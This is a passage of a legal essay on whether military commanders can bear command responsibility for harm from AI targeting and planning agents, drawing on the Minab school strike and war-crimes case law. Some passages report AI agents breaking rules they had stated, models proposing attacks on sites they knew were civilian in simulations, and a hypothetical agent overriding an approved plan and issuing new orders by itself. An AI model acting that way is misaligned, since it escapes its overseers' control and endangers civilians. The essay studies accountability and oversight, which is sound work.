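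Fewer of the people best placed to do such checks remained. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the staff's work. Bloomberg's sources said, according to EconoTimes, that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site.

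### What the inquiries have established

Reports differ on AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it human error in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people. But Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, said that Maven used the old military label and included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found reliance on AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and old images.

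Both accounts can be true. People let the record go out of date, and the software then turned it into a recommendation that other people had less reason, or less time, to question. The Belgrade bombing shows that a military can make the same mistake without AI. Maven may still have made people less likely to catch this error, especially if most of its recommendations were sound and reviewers had learned to expect that.

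The role of Anthropic's Claude, which Maven used at the time, is less certain. The Decoder describes it as part of a system that suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One reports that it helped users work with Maven's other components and did not recommend targets directly. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude chose the school. It is also not public what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they spent on the site, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

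The full findings might answer these questions, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, according to Bloomberg's sources, senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them.

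In September, the UN mission announced that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both strikes were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply to an individual.

Under Article 57, whether the error began with a person or a program matters less than whether those who planned and decided upon the attack did what they feasibly could. The reviewers' best defence, which appears in Semafor's report, is that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. The Rendulic rule would protect an officer who had only that information and no practical way to get more, but it would give less protection to one who could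 have requested the newer image. It does not excuse the people who built a process in which an analyst's warning could sit for years without reaching anyone who approved targets.

A human decision protects civilians only if the person making it has seen evidence that could change it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision at Minab too. If he is right, Cooper's promise was kept there, but the missiles still hit a school.

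Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could work well if the software compares new images with old records and sends any mismatch to an analyst. If it uses the same databases as the system that proposed the target, it may only repeat their errors and make them seem more certain. The new checks also affect what the law requires, because a headquarters that can quickly find outdated labels can no longer call that check infeasible.

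### The bridge plan under review

Suppose the commander in the bridge example gave the agent only the original one-sentence intent and then approved Plan A, which had the higher score. The commander read only a summary, which listed the water station as a supply node, with no source or date. No intelligence officer had confirmed the target.

Article 57 clearly applies to the commander, who decided on the attack. It probably also applies to any staff officer who passed the plan upward or chose what went into the summary. The artillery crew have a narrower duty to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but they are unlikely to learn that from the little they are told.

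The commander might argue that the summary was the only information available. That would be persuasive if the brigade had lost its connection to the underlying data and was taking fire from the site. But in a working headquarters, the commander could have opened the target's record, asked for a recent image or called the intelligence officer. The 0600 deadline is a weak excuse unless something outside the headquarters imposed it. A commander who is short of time can also drop or delay the one doubtful strike without abandoning the whole attack.

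If the summary gave the expected civilian deaths, the commander would have seen 30 for Plan A and two for Plan B. Thirty is unusually high for a strike on a supply node, so the commander should have asked about the site. If the summary left out the estimate, the commander should have asked for it, since nobody can judge proportionality without one.

A summary that showed only the top-scoring plan would have left out Plan B. If the commander had asked for the plan with the fewest civilian deaths, the agent could have produced Plan B immediately, and comparing the two plans would have shown how much of Plan A's lead depended on shelling one site.

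Whether a careless approval met the duty of precaution is a separate question from whether it can also help prove that the commander knew of a crime. The commander's position on precaution is poor because the missing checks would have been easy to make. If the approval form had included a line for the name of the person who confirmed each target, and the date, the commander would have seen a blank beside "supply node" and had a reason to call and check.

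## Deciding whether an AI agent can be a subordinate in law

A prosecutor can charge a commander for approving a bad plan, because the approval is the commander's own act. Command responsibility instead requires a crime by a subordinate, and in the bridge example the attack on the water station originated in the AI agent's plan. The doctrine can apply to that plan only if the law treats the agent as a subordinate and the plan as a crime, or as part of one.

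### Effective control

In 1992 guards at the Čelebići prison camp in central Bosnia killed, tortured and raped Serb detainees. The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) later tried four men over the camp, including Zejnil Delalić, who had helped coordinate local forces. The news service IWPR reported that the trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards.

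Prosecutors appealed, arguing that an ability to influence the guards should be enough. The appeal judges affirmed the acquittal, according to ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001). They held that even substantial influence over subordinates falls short of the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, from the UN court that took over the tribunal's work, reprints their reasoning.

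Later the same month, trial judges applied this test to Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician with "tremendous influence and power" who had sometimes given troops orders. Case Matrix Network, which collects war-crimes case law, quotes their finding that he lacked effective control. The judges convicted him on other grounds. The same reasoning would exclude many people who shape an agent's plans from command responsibility. For example, a vendor's engineer may have more influence on an attack plan than any officer in the headquarters, but no power to stop the attack.

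The most detailed guidance comes from the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese armed movement whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court (2016) convicted him as their commander and listed ten signs of effective control in its trial judgment. The International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the conviction on appeal by majority. The majority based its decision on the scope of the charges and the measures Bemba had taken, so the list is still a useful guide.

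| Sign of effective control | Whether it carries over to a planning agent |
|---|---|
| The commander's official position and actual tasks | Yes, if the post includes tasking the agent |
| Power to issue orders | Yes, through the mission and its limits |
| Capacity to ensure compliance | Partly, through testing and logs |
| Capacity to move units or change the command structure | Yes, by reassigning the agent |
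| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline, and to start investigations | Replacement, removal and investigation only |
| Authority to send forces into action and withdraw them | Yes, by starting or stopping the agent |
| Control over the means of war, such as communications and weapons | Yes, by cutting its data or its links to units |
| Control over finances | Hardly, except through the vendor's contract |
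| Capacity to represent the forces to outsiders | No |
| Representing the ideology to which subordinates adhere | No |

The judges treated these signs as evidence to weigh, not as separate legal requirements. They also described signs that control is missing, such as a weak chain of command or troops who ignore orders. A commander whose agent kept breaking its stated limits could therefore use that record as a defence, but it would also raise the question of why the agent was still running.

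### The subordinate's crime

Besides effective control, command responsibility requires that the subordinate committed a crime. The tribunal's clearest ruling on this concerned Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian government forces in Srebrenica. In 2006 trial judges convicted him of failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees in the town in the winter of 1992–93.

The people who killed and beat the prisoners included guards and outsiders, and the trial judges did not find that any of them were Orić's subordinates. The judges connected Orić to the crimes through the military police, which held the prisoners, and in particular through its commander, Atif Krdžić, the only guilty subordinate they identified. They called Krdžić "ultimately responsible" for the murders and cruel treatment but did not explain what form his guilt took.

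The ICTY (2008) overturned the superior's conviction on appeal, holding that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a subordinate is criminally responsible, as well as proving the elements that concern the superior. The trial judges had not made the findings needed to support any of the possible grounds for the guilt of the subordinate, Krdžić. He had stayed away from the detention sites while the killings increased, but the trial judges had not found that his absence substantially affected the crimes, that he knew it helped the killers, or that he controlled the guards.

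The trial judges had also examined only whether Orić knew of the crimes at the detention sites. The appeal judges considered this a different question from whether he knew of Krdžić's criminal conduct.

The Orić ruling is a serious obstacle to treating an agent as a subordinate. People had certainly died in Srebrenica, and the trial judges had found that Orić knew of at least one killing, but the case failed because no one had established the guilt of the only person who connected him to the crimes. An agent's guilt is even harder to establish because no court can try an agent.

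The International Criminal Court is not bound by the Yugoslavia tribunal, but its trial judges in Bemba cited the Orić ruling and also required that the commander's forces had actually committed crimes. Prosecutors don't have to name the individual perpetrators if they identify the perpetrators' unit and show that it was under the commander's control.

### The comparison with soldiers

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) nevertheless believe that the law can treat some machines as subordinates. Their paper, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, considers weapons that choose targets inside an enemy's computer networks. They point out that soldiers also make independent decisions, but within a system of command that limits those decisions. An autonomous weapon works within the same system, although its commander controls it by technical means rather than the personal and institutional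 means used with soldiers.

They find that most of the signs of effective control in the Bemba judgment apply to such weapons. How much control the commander has depends on the design. Control is strong when the weapon sends live reports and the commander can abort the attack. Control is doubtful when the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or works inside a sealed network, as the Stuxnet worm did at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. If a weapon pursues a goal of its own, they accept that the commander has no effective control and command responsibility does not arise.

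Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon that departs from its instructions, unlike a soldier who disobeys, is still carrying out the order but has processed the information differently. This fairly describes an agent that misreads an image of a water station. It is less convincing for the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* that wrote out a rule and then broke it. Those agents were still trying to finish their assigned task, so on this theory they might remain under control, but it is hard to see what would then count as disobedience.

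Spadaro replies that control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. Commanders can replace, withdraw, redirect or limit any of their weapons, but no one considers those weapons subordinates. Spadaro also considers the Bemba list largely human-centred, because discipline, promotion and ideology make sense only for people.

The howitzer argument is the better of the two. A court could set aside the signs that don't fit an agent, since it never has to find all ten. But the judges drew up the list to decide who controlled a group of troops, and they assumed that the troops were people. Meeting most of the signs can therefore show that a commander controls an agent, but not that the agent can be a subordinate.

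The wording of the treaties favours Spadaro. Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. The Rome Statute refers to crimes "committed by forces" and "subordinates", and gives the court jurisdiction only over natural persons. Its Article 22 also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers can argue that this rule covers only the definitions of offences, not the rules on who is liable for them. Even so, a judge would need a good reason to convict a commander on the ground that software resembles a soldier.

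### Whether a harmful act is enough

Even if an agent could be a subordinate, it would have to commit a crime before its commander could be held responsible. Buchan and Tsagourias think the physical element of a crime is enough, such as an attack on a civilian network. In their view, the mental element matters for blaming the person who acted, but the act is wrongful without it. They add that command responsibility punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty to prevent and repress crimes, so the subordinate need not be guilty.

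Judges have disagreed about whether the superior is liable for the subordinate's crime or only for neglecting a duty. In the Halilović case (2005), trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander does not share the responsibility of the subordinates who committed the crimes. Meloni (2007) reports that prosecutors, who had asked for 18 years, blamed this view for Orić's two-year sentence. The trial judges in Bemba held instead that Article 28 makes superiors criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes.

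The theory of neglect doesn't remove the need for a guilty subordinate. The Yugoslavia tribunal was the theory's main source of support, but its appeal judges still required a guilty subordinate in Orić. Buchan and Tsagourias cite a paragraph of that appeal for the point that a commander need not know the perpetrators' identities. In the same paragraph, the judges also held that prosecutors must prove that guilty subordinates existed, regardless of how precisely they have to identify them.

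Their other reasons are weaker. They note that a commander must act before a crime is complete and investigate before anyone knows who is guilty. This is true, but it concerns the commander's duties at the time, not what a court must find before it convicts. They also note that courts have applied command responsibility to inchoate crimes, such as attempts. But someone who attempts a crime intends to commit it, whereas the agent at the bridge contributed to the act without intent.

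Accepting the physical element alone would also change the law for human soldiers. Suppose a gunner fires at a building that everyone sincerely believes is an ammunition store, and it turns out to be a clinic. The gunner has made a mistake but committed no crime of intent. If the physical element were enough, the strike would count as an underlying crime, and the gunner's superior could face trial for failing to prevent it. The prosecution would still have to prove the superior's own fault, but the doctrine would extend to many honest mistakes that do not involve AI.

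Buchan and Tsagourias also suggest that a weapon might satisfy the mental element. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. They argue that a weapon can detect a circumstance and that its code can make the result of an attack virtually certain. Spadaro objects that the mental element implies blameworthiness, which only people can have.

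The bridge case poses a more practical difficulty, because an agent working from a wrong label is not aware that the target is civilian, even if storing and using information counts as awareness. This theory would work best against an agent that had the correct label and proposed the attack anyway, as models did in Drinkall's simulations.

### The soldier with an excuse

Buchan and Tsagourias support their view with the example of a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may escape conviction, but they believe a commander who failed to prevent the killing would still be liable. If so, a superior can be liable even when the subordinate is not guilty, and this may also be true when the subordinate is a machine.

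Many criminal lawyers would accept the result for the soldier. They distinguish a justification, such as self-defence, which makes the act lawful, from an excuse, such as insanity, which leaves the act unlawful but means the person does not deserve punishment. Spadaro cites a later book by Chantal Meloni, who argues that a superior can be liable for failing to prevent an excused act, or for failing to report it to the authorities who would judge the excuse. On her account, the superior would not be liable for failing to punish someone who cannot be punished.

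Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, while a machine lacks a guilty mind in every case. That difference is real, but it does not settle the matter. If the law really does accept a crime without a mental element in rare cases, Buchan and Tsagourias could reasonably ask why it should not do so in common ones.

A better answer is that insanity often leaves the mental element in place. The Rome Statute excuses people whose mental illness destroys their capacity to appreciate the unlawfulness or nature of their conduct, or to control it. A soldier who shoots villagers because he believes God has ordered it still knows that they are people and means to kill them. He has the intent that the crime requires, and his illness removes only the blame. His case therefore doesn't show that a crime can exist without intent, which an AI agent lacks.

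Some illnesses do remove intent. A soldier might fire at a family while hallucinating that they are trees. That soldier is much closer to an AI agent that treats a water station as a supply node, but the commander's liability is also least certain in such cases. Neither article names a case in which a court convicted a superior over such a killing. If the commander knew of the hallucinations and gave the soldier the rifle anyway, a prosecutor would probably prefer to charge the commander for that act.

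### A duty to punish that nobody can perform

Commanders must also respond after a crime. The trial judges in Bemba held that a superior with disciplinary powers must use them, and that one without such powers may have to propose a sanction to someone who has them or send the case to prosecutors. At a minimum, the superior must have the facts investigated.

Of these measures, only the investigation works for software. Spadaro concludes that a superior who can never punish a weapon, or refer it for prosecution, cannot have effective control over it. This goes further than the case law, which requires an ability to prevent *or* punish. Case Matrix Network quotes an appeal ruling on Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, which held that effective control does not necessarily require the ability to prevent a crime. If the power to punish can sometimes be enough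 without the power to prevent, the reverse may also be true, since Orić's trial judges had convicted him only of failing to prevent crimes.

Spadaro is more convincing about the purpose of the doctrine. *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, an extract in the ICRC casebook, includes the pre-trial judges' view that responsible command involves the possibility of imposing discipline. The judges were deciding what counts as an organised armed group, but the point applies naturally to a superior's relationship with subordinates.

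Buchan and Tsagourias try to preserve the duty by changing what it requires. The Rome Statute requires commanders to "repress" crimes, and the Bemba trial judges noted that the word can mean to subdue, restrain or hold back. On that reading, a commander could repress a weapon's crimes by correcting its code or withdrawing it. But repairing an agent serves only to prevent future crimes, and the judges also held that repression includes punishing the forces responsible and that its purpose is to bring offenders to justice as well as to prevent future crimes.

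The law sometimes excuses a commander from punishing, because it requires only measures within that commander's power. A lieutenant who cannot convene a court martial has done enough by reporting the crime to someone who can. The duty to punish a human offender then passes to that authority, but no authority can take on the duty when the offender is an AI agent.

Dropping the duty to punish altogether would leave a large gap, because it is the part of the doctrine that covers commanders who learn of a crime only afterwards. A captain who first hears of a massacre the next morning could not have prevented it, but can still be liable for burying the report. Without the duty, if the offender were an AI agent, the captain would only have to get it fixed. That would protect other villages, but nobody would be answerable for the massacre.

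An agent might one day have legal personality, as companies do. Some countries already convict companies and fine them or suspend their licences, but Spadaro points out that these penalties also affect the companies' managers and owners. Deactivating a weapon stops it from causing more harm, so she goes slightly too far in doubting that reprogramming or deactivation serves any of the usual aims of punishment. But deactivation does not express blame or deter anyone, and giving software legal personality would not change that.

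### Digital subordinates

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose dividing the role of subordinate between the software and the people behind it. Their proposal is the most relevant to planning agents because it concerns systems that recommend targets for human approval. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to Hamas operatives and initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of up to 10%.

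Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat these systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to see that the software is properly designed, tested and updated. The commander would also have to monitor it, be able to override it and question its recommendations. Discipline after a violation would fall on the responsible humans. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders, because each has authority over some part of the system.

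As a description of good supervision, this resembles Nichols's advice to treat agents as subordinates, but it is incomplete as criminal law because it does not explain who committed the underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy direct discipline at humans because, they write, the systems "are not sentient and are not making decisions autonomously". Yet they also call AI "a decision-shaping actor within the chain of command" and write that in many cases the system does most of the decision-making with little or no human input.

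Some of this tension is only apparent, because a staff officer is certainly a subordinate but shapes decisions without making them. An AI system could therefore, in principle, be a subordinate without having the final say. But a staff officer can commit a crime by knowingly helping to prepare an unlawful attack. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no capacity for agency or intent, which means that it cannot commit such a crime.

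Prosecutors have to find a guilty human. If an intelligence officer knowingly passed on a false target, that officer is the subordinate who committed the crime, and calling the software a second subordinate adds nothing. If every human involved made an honest mistake, calling the software a subordinate does not create a crime. The term "digital subordinate" would add very little to an indictment, though it would be useful in a training manual, where it could remind commanders to check the agent's work.

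The proposal to count developers as commanders is harder to defend. In Bemba, the trial judges required a commander to be senior to the perpetrators in some formal or informal hierarchy and to have control over them at the relevant time. A developer who wrote an agent's scoring two years before an attack cannot call it off and may not know about it. Kordić lacked effective control over troops even though he gave them orders, so writing code for them should not be enough to establish control.

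Buchan and Tsagourias also want to extend the doctrine, but not to manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorise a weapon. They would include a programmer only if that person shares control of a particular operation with its commander, which they expect to be very exceptional. An example might be a contractor who sits in the headquarters, decides how the agent may operate that night and can stop it, though someone with that much power resembles a commander in the ordinary sense.

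### Whether a planner fits worse than a weapon

Buchan, Tsagourias and Spadaro all wrote about weapons, which carry out strikes themselves. An agent that only proposes plans is in some ways easier to fit into the doctrine, because its commander has almost complete power to prevent harm by rejecting the plan, and because the agent does work that human subordinates have always done.

Command responsibility can extend to crimes in which a human subordinate's role was only to give advice. In Orić, the appeal judges confirmed that a superior can be liable when subordinates plan, instigate, order or assist a crime, as well as when they carry it out. A major who plans a massacre from headquarters can therefore be the guilty subordinate. The Rome Statute does not list planning separately, but a human planner could still be liable under it for contributing to the crime.

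A planning agent is a harder case than a weapon. When a weapon destroys a clinic, Buchan and Tsagourias can at least call the harmful physical act the crime. A planning agent produces a map and a list of tasks, which harm nobody until people act on them. A major's plan is criminal because of what the major knew and intended, and without that knowledge and intent, a plan that lists a water station as a supply node is only a bad plan.

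The commander's approval creates a further difficulty. Command responsibility usually concerns a superior who stood by while others committed a crime. By approving Plan A, the commander ordered the attack, so it would be strange to charge the commander with failing to prevent it. When the same conduct proves both direct liability and command responsibility, international tribunals have preferred direct liability and would treat the superior's position as a reason for a heavier sentence.

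An agent that replans and issues orders by itself is closer to a weapon. If it replaced an approved Plan B with Plan A and sent the guns new coordinates, the commander's fault would be setting loose limits or failing to intervene, which is much more like the fault of a negligent superior. The physical-element theory would also be easier to apply, since no officer would have made a fresh decision between the agent's output and the order to fire. But a crew would still fire the guns and the agent would still have no intent, so although greater autonomy makes the agent behave more like a subordinate, the agent still wouldn't have committed the crime that the doctrine requires.

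### Crimes by people who use the agent

Human subordinates remain fully within the doctrine when they use an agent to commit a crime, and Spadaro agrees with Buchan and Tsagourias on this. Suppose the intelligence officer at the bridge recognises the water station, wants the town to go without water, and confirms the station as a supply node so that the agent will keep it in the plan. The officer has used the agent as a means to help bring about a deliberate attack on a civilian object. If the brigade commander has effective control over the officer, learns of the deception and lets the attack go ahead, command responsibility applies in the ordinary way.

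None of the difficulties with the agent arise in that case, because the officer can form intent, and the commander can countermand the confirmation, suspend the officer and report the crime. A major standing between the two in the chain of command would not matter, because the appeal judges in Orić held that intermediaries are legally irrelevant if effective control exists. A shared login would not necessarily defeat the case either. If prosecutors could establish from the log that someone in the targeting cell had deliberately falsified the label, they could identify the culprit by unit, though they would still have to prove that person's intent.

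Contractors can also be subordinates. A civilian analyst who works in the headquarters and takes its orders may well be one of the "other persons" under a commander's control. The commander might be unable to discipline the analyst but could remove them from the operation and refer the matter to prosecutors. If an engineer works at the vendor's office, the headquarters can complain to the company, but that gives it influence over the engineer, not effective control.

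The engineer's own manager might be a superior in law, since the doctrine also covers civilians. Spadaro would allow liability there only if the engineer had committed a war crime. Prosecutors would have to prove the engineer's mental element, a link to the armed conflict and a causal connection between the programming and the attack. Timing could also be a problem, because the engineer may have done much of the work before the war began, when the law of armed conflict did not yet apply. An engineer who deliberately built an agent to hide civilian sites during a war might meet these conditions, but one who chose poor training data five years earlier almost certainly would not.

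Carelessness by a human subordinate is the most difficult case. The intelligence officer might suspect that the label is wrong but confirm it without opening the latest image. Spadaro notes that, according to the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, a reckless attack on civilians can be "wilful". The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which the International Criminal Court's appeal judges have interpreted as requiring virtual certainty about future events. The officer might therefore have committed an underlying crime under the Protocol but not under the Statute, and the brigade commander's liability as a superior would differ accordingly.

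If the officer, the commander and the gun crew all believed that the site was a supply node, there was no crime of intent for the commander to prevent or punish. A prosecutor relying on command responsibility for the Minab strike would face the same problem, because no published finding shows that anyone who selected or approved that target knew it was a school.

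## Proving what the commander knew and failed to prevent

Even if a court accepts the agent as a subordinate, or a human operator knowingly used it to commit a crime, the prosecutor must prove that the commander had the required knowledge and then failed to act. Both elements concern the commander's own conduct, so they are easier to apply to an AI planner than the rules about subordinates.

### What counts as knowledge

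Actual knowledge is the simplest standard. Buchan and Tsagourias imagine a weapon that reports each target before attacking it. If it reports a civilian network and the commander lets it continue, a court could infer that the commander knew. They would not draw that inference from reports that were incomplete, unintelligible or too long to manage. In the bridge example, the agent called the water station a supply node, so the commander did not know what the plan would hit, and the case would depend on a lower standard.

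At the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, superiors could be liable for crimes they "had reason to know" about. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* reprints the main rulings. In the Čelebići appeal, the judges held that general information, such as a report that some soldiers are violent or unstable or have been drinking before a mission, is enough if it would put the superior on notice of possible unlawful acts. The information had to be available to the superior, but the superior need not have read it. The judges also held that failing to acquire information was not an offence in itself.

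Information gives a commander enough warning if it alerts them to the risk of a crime and justifies further inquiry, even if the crime is not likely. Pavle Strugar commanded Yugoslav forces around Dubrovnik in 1991, and his troops had already shelled the Old Town unlawfully. Before they attacked Srđ, a hill above the city, there was a real risk that they would do it again. The trial judges thought this insufficient without a "substantial likelihood" of unlawful shelling. In 2008 the appeal judges ruled that requiring a substantial likelihood was an error of law.

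Notice must also match the type of crime. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison, the appeal judges held that information about beatings was not automatically notice of torture, which also requires a prohibited purpose. Trial judges later found that in one incident the Bosnian general Rasim Delić had reason to know that his subordinates would treat prisoners cruelly, but not that they would murder them, according to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Rasim Delić (TC)*. The same distinction could decide a case involving an AI planner. A commander who receives a report that an agent misreads images has notice that civilian sites may be attacked by mistake, but not necessarily that an operator will attack one deliberately.

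Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in Bemba read this as imposing "more of an active duty" to find out what the troops were doing, whether or not information was available at the time. Buchan and Tsagourias describe the result as a negligence standard. The trial judges did not decide the point, so this reading rests mainly on the pre-trial ruling.

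### Warnings about a planner

The two standards give different answers when a warning exists but has not reached the commander, or when nobody has looked for one.

| Before the attack | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|
| An unread test report in the commander's files shows that the agent mislabels water stations | Probably notice | Notice |
| A reviewer caught the same error last week and told the commander | Notice | Notice |
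| The vendor warned the procurement office, which told nobody | Probably no notice | Notice if a reasonable inquiry would have found the warning |
| Nobody tested the agent | Little basis for notice | Notice if a reasonable test would have exposed the fault |
| Nobody can interpret the agent's reasoning | No notice from this alone | A reason to test the agent before using it |

Under the tribunals' standard, a commander can benefit from ignorance, because ordering tests may produce information that prosecutors later use to convict them. Article 28 removes most of that advantage. But a prosecutor must still prove what an inquiry would have found, since an agent might have passed every reasonable test and failed for the first time at the bridge.

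An earlier near-miss is stronger evidence of what a commander knew than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. In the case of Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura, the appeal judges held that a failure to punish past offences is relevant to whether a superior had notice of new ones, but does not automatically prove it. They reasoned that subordinates are likely to take a superior's silence as acceptance. Silence does not encourage an AI agent, but an uncorrected software fault may recur more predictably than a soldier's crime. If the commander has since replaced the model, the near-miss might no longer be a fair warning, but the commander would need test results to show that the fault was gone.

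Buchan and Tsagourias would also count technical reports, press coverage of defects and errors in training exercises as possible notice. A commander might be at fault for not installing an available update that better distinguishes civilian sites, or for allowing automatic updates without limiting what they can change. Lack of technical expertise would be no excuse. Buchan and Tsagourias would not impose liability if the commander examined the information and reached a reasonable conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

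After the Minab strike, a commander could argue under the tribunals' test that the analyst's lost note about the school was never available. A court applying Article 28 would also ask whether a reasonable inquiry would have uncovered it.

### Whether anyone can know what an opaque system will do

Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard once AI-enabled systems carry out various tasks within a mission. They would replace it with a standard of "reasonability", supported by much broader training. Commanders would have to learn how to operate a system and the circumstances, environments and levels of risk in which they may use it. Enough officers would need this training so that a court could compare the accused with their peers.

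They would also make acquisition officials accountable for reviewing weapons properly. If an approved weapon's violations were objectively foreseeable, those officials "and not the commander" should face criminal liability. This goes too far in excusing the commander, because a fault may be foreseeable both to the official who approved the system and to the officer who receives the test report.

Their point about training is more persuasive. It is hard to say what a reasonable commander would have done with a planning agent when few officers have used one. Until armies develop common practices, prosecutors may have to rely on manuals and technical experts, neither of which can show what a competent commander would have done under pressure.

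Nobody could predict every plan an agent might write, but the existing legal standard is only what a reasonable commander should have known in the circumstances, and the tribunals did not require notice of a specific crime. A commander can learn how often an agent fails, and on what kinds of sites, without understanding why. The Čelebići judges likewise did not expect a commander to explain why a soldier was unstable.

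Scharf and Bazzy keep the negligence standard because it would encourage more careful use of AI, though they concede that opaque systems make it hard to apply. Saxon (2016) is more doubtful in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. He warns that proving the mental element may be impossible when an autonomous weapon acts too quickly for anyone to supervise it, and that courts should not stretch criminal law at the expense of fairness to the accused. His concern applies fully to a planning agent that revises a plan and sends out new orders within seconds, but less to one whose plans wait for approval.

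### Miller's definition of human control

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, defines it as the control needed for responsible command. Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer, would require designers to build weapons so that commanders can do three things:

- understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, and explain them to their forces;
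- restrict, at a minimum, when and where it operates;
- investigate the causes of any unexpected action.

In his example, an autonomous anti-tank weapon mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a human would. The commander might still use it on a road far from any town, at an hour with little civilian traffic and with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander would have to set no-fire areas or have a human supervise the weapon directly. The tested error rate therefore determines both whether the army should buy the weapon and where it may operate.

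A planning agent could follow the same scheme. An agent that often confuses utilities with supply depots might be safe for planning a desert crossing but unsuitable for planning artillery fire in a town. Miller's definition does not require the agent to be a subordinate, because it bases a system's design requirements on the commander's duties. His claim that a commander could be criminally liable for inadequate control is harder to defend, since command responsibility would still require an underlying crime.

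Miller argues that an unexpected action is unforeseeable only the first time it happens, and that the commander must then investigate and reconsider whether to trust the system. This is a sensible rule for supervision, but "the first time" is ambiguous when a hundred headquarters use the same model. The second headquarters to suffer a fault may not have heard about the earlier one. Its commander would then have a reasonable defence under the tribunals' standard, though a weaker one under Article 28 if an incident database was easy to search. The second error might also be a different type, and the Krnojelac ruling would prevent a court from treating every mistake as notice of every other.

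If investigators cannot find the cause, Miller thinks the only likely options are to restrict the system severely or stop using it. This shifts the argument from what the commander knew to what measures the commander should take.

### What the Bemba appeal changed

Bemba took several steps after reports of crimes by his troops. An early inquiry led to the trial of seven soldiers for pillaging minor items and small sums of money. He gave a speech to troops, met the UN representative, wrote letters and sent further missions to collect information. The trial judges considered these steps inadequate and listed others he could have taken, including training and supervising his troops better, issuing clearer orders and conducting full investigations.

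Three of the five appeal judges found serious errors in this reasoning. In the 2018 judgment, the International Criminal Court held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. Commanders may weigh costs and benefits and choose the least disruptive measure if they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify concrete steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in comparable circumstances. The accused does not have to prove that the steps taken were enough.

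The majority also thought the trial judges had given too little weight to Bemba's position as a distant commander with troops in a foreign country. His investigators depended on local authorities for access, travel and contact with civilians. The trial judges had treated his wish to protect his movement's image as evidence against him, but the majority pointed out that a commander can have that motive and still take effective measures.

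The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists two other errors that would matter in a case about software. The trial judges had assessed Bemba's measures against a whole wave of alleged crimes, although the proven crimes within the charges were one murder, 20 rapes and five acts of pillaging. They had also faulted him for not moving his troops away from civilians, although the charges had not identified this as a measure he should have taken. A prosecutor who thinks a commander should have suspended an agent would therefore have to include that measure in the charges and connect it to the attacks in the case.

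Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański dissented in a joint opinion and would have confirmed the conviction (ICC, 2018). They objected that Bemba had not pointed to any attempt to investigate that had proved impossible. One contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argued that the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 call for high expectations, and that the majority had set quite a low standard. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that general distinctions based on location could let distant commanders avoid their duties.

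The dissenters have a good point about the facts, since difficulties matter more when a commander has tried to overcome them. The majority's demand for specific measures is still sound. After an attack goes wrong, anyone can list things the commander might have done, but a long list does not prove that any of them was reasonable beforehand.

### Whether to suspend the agent

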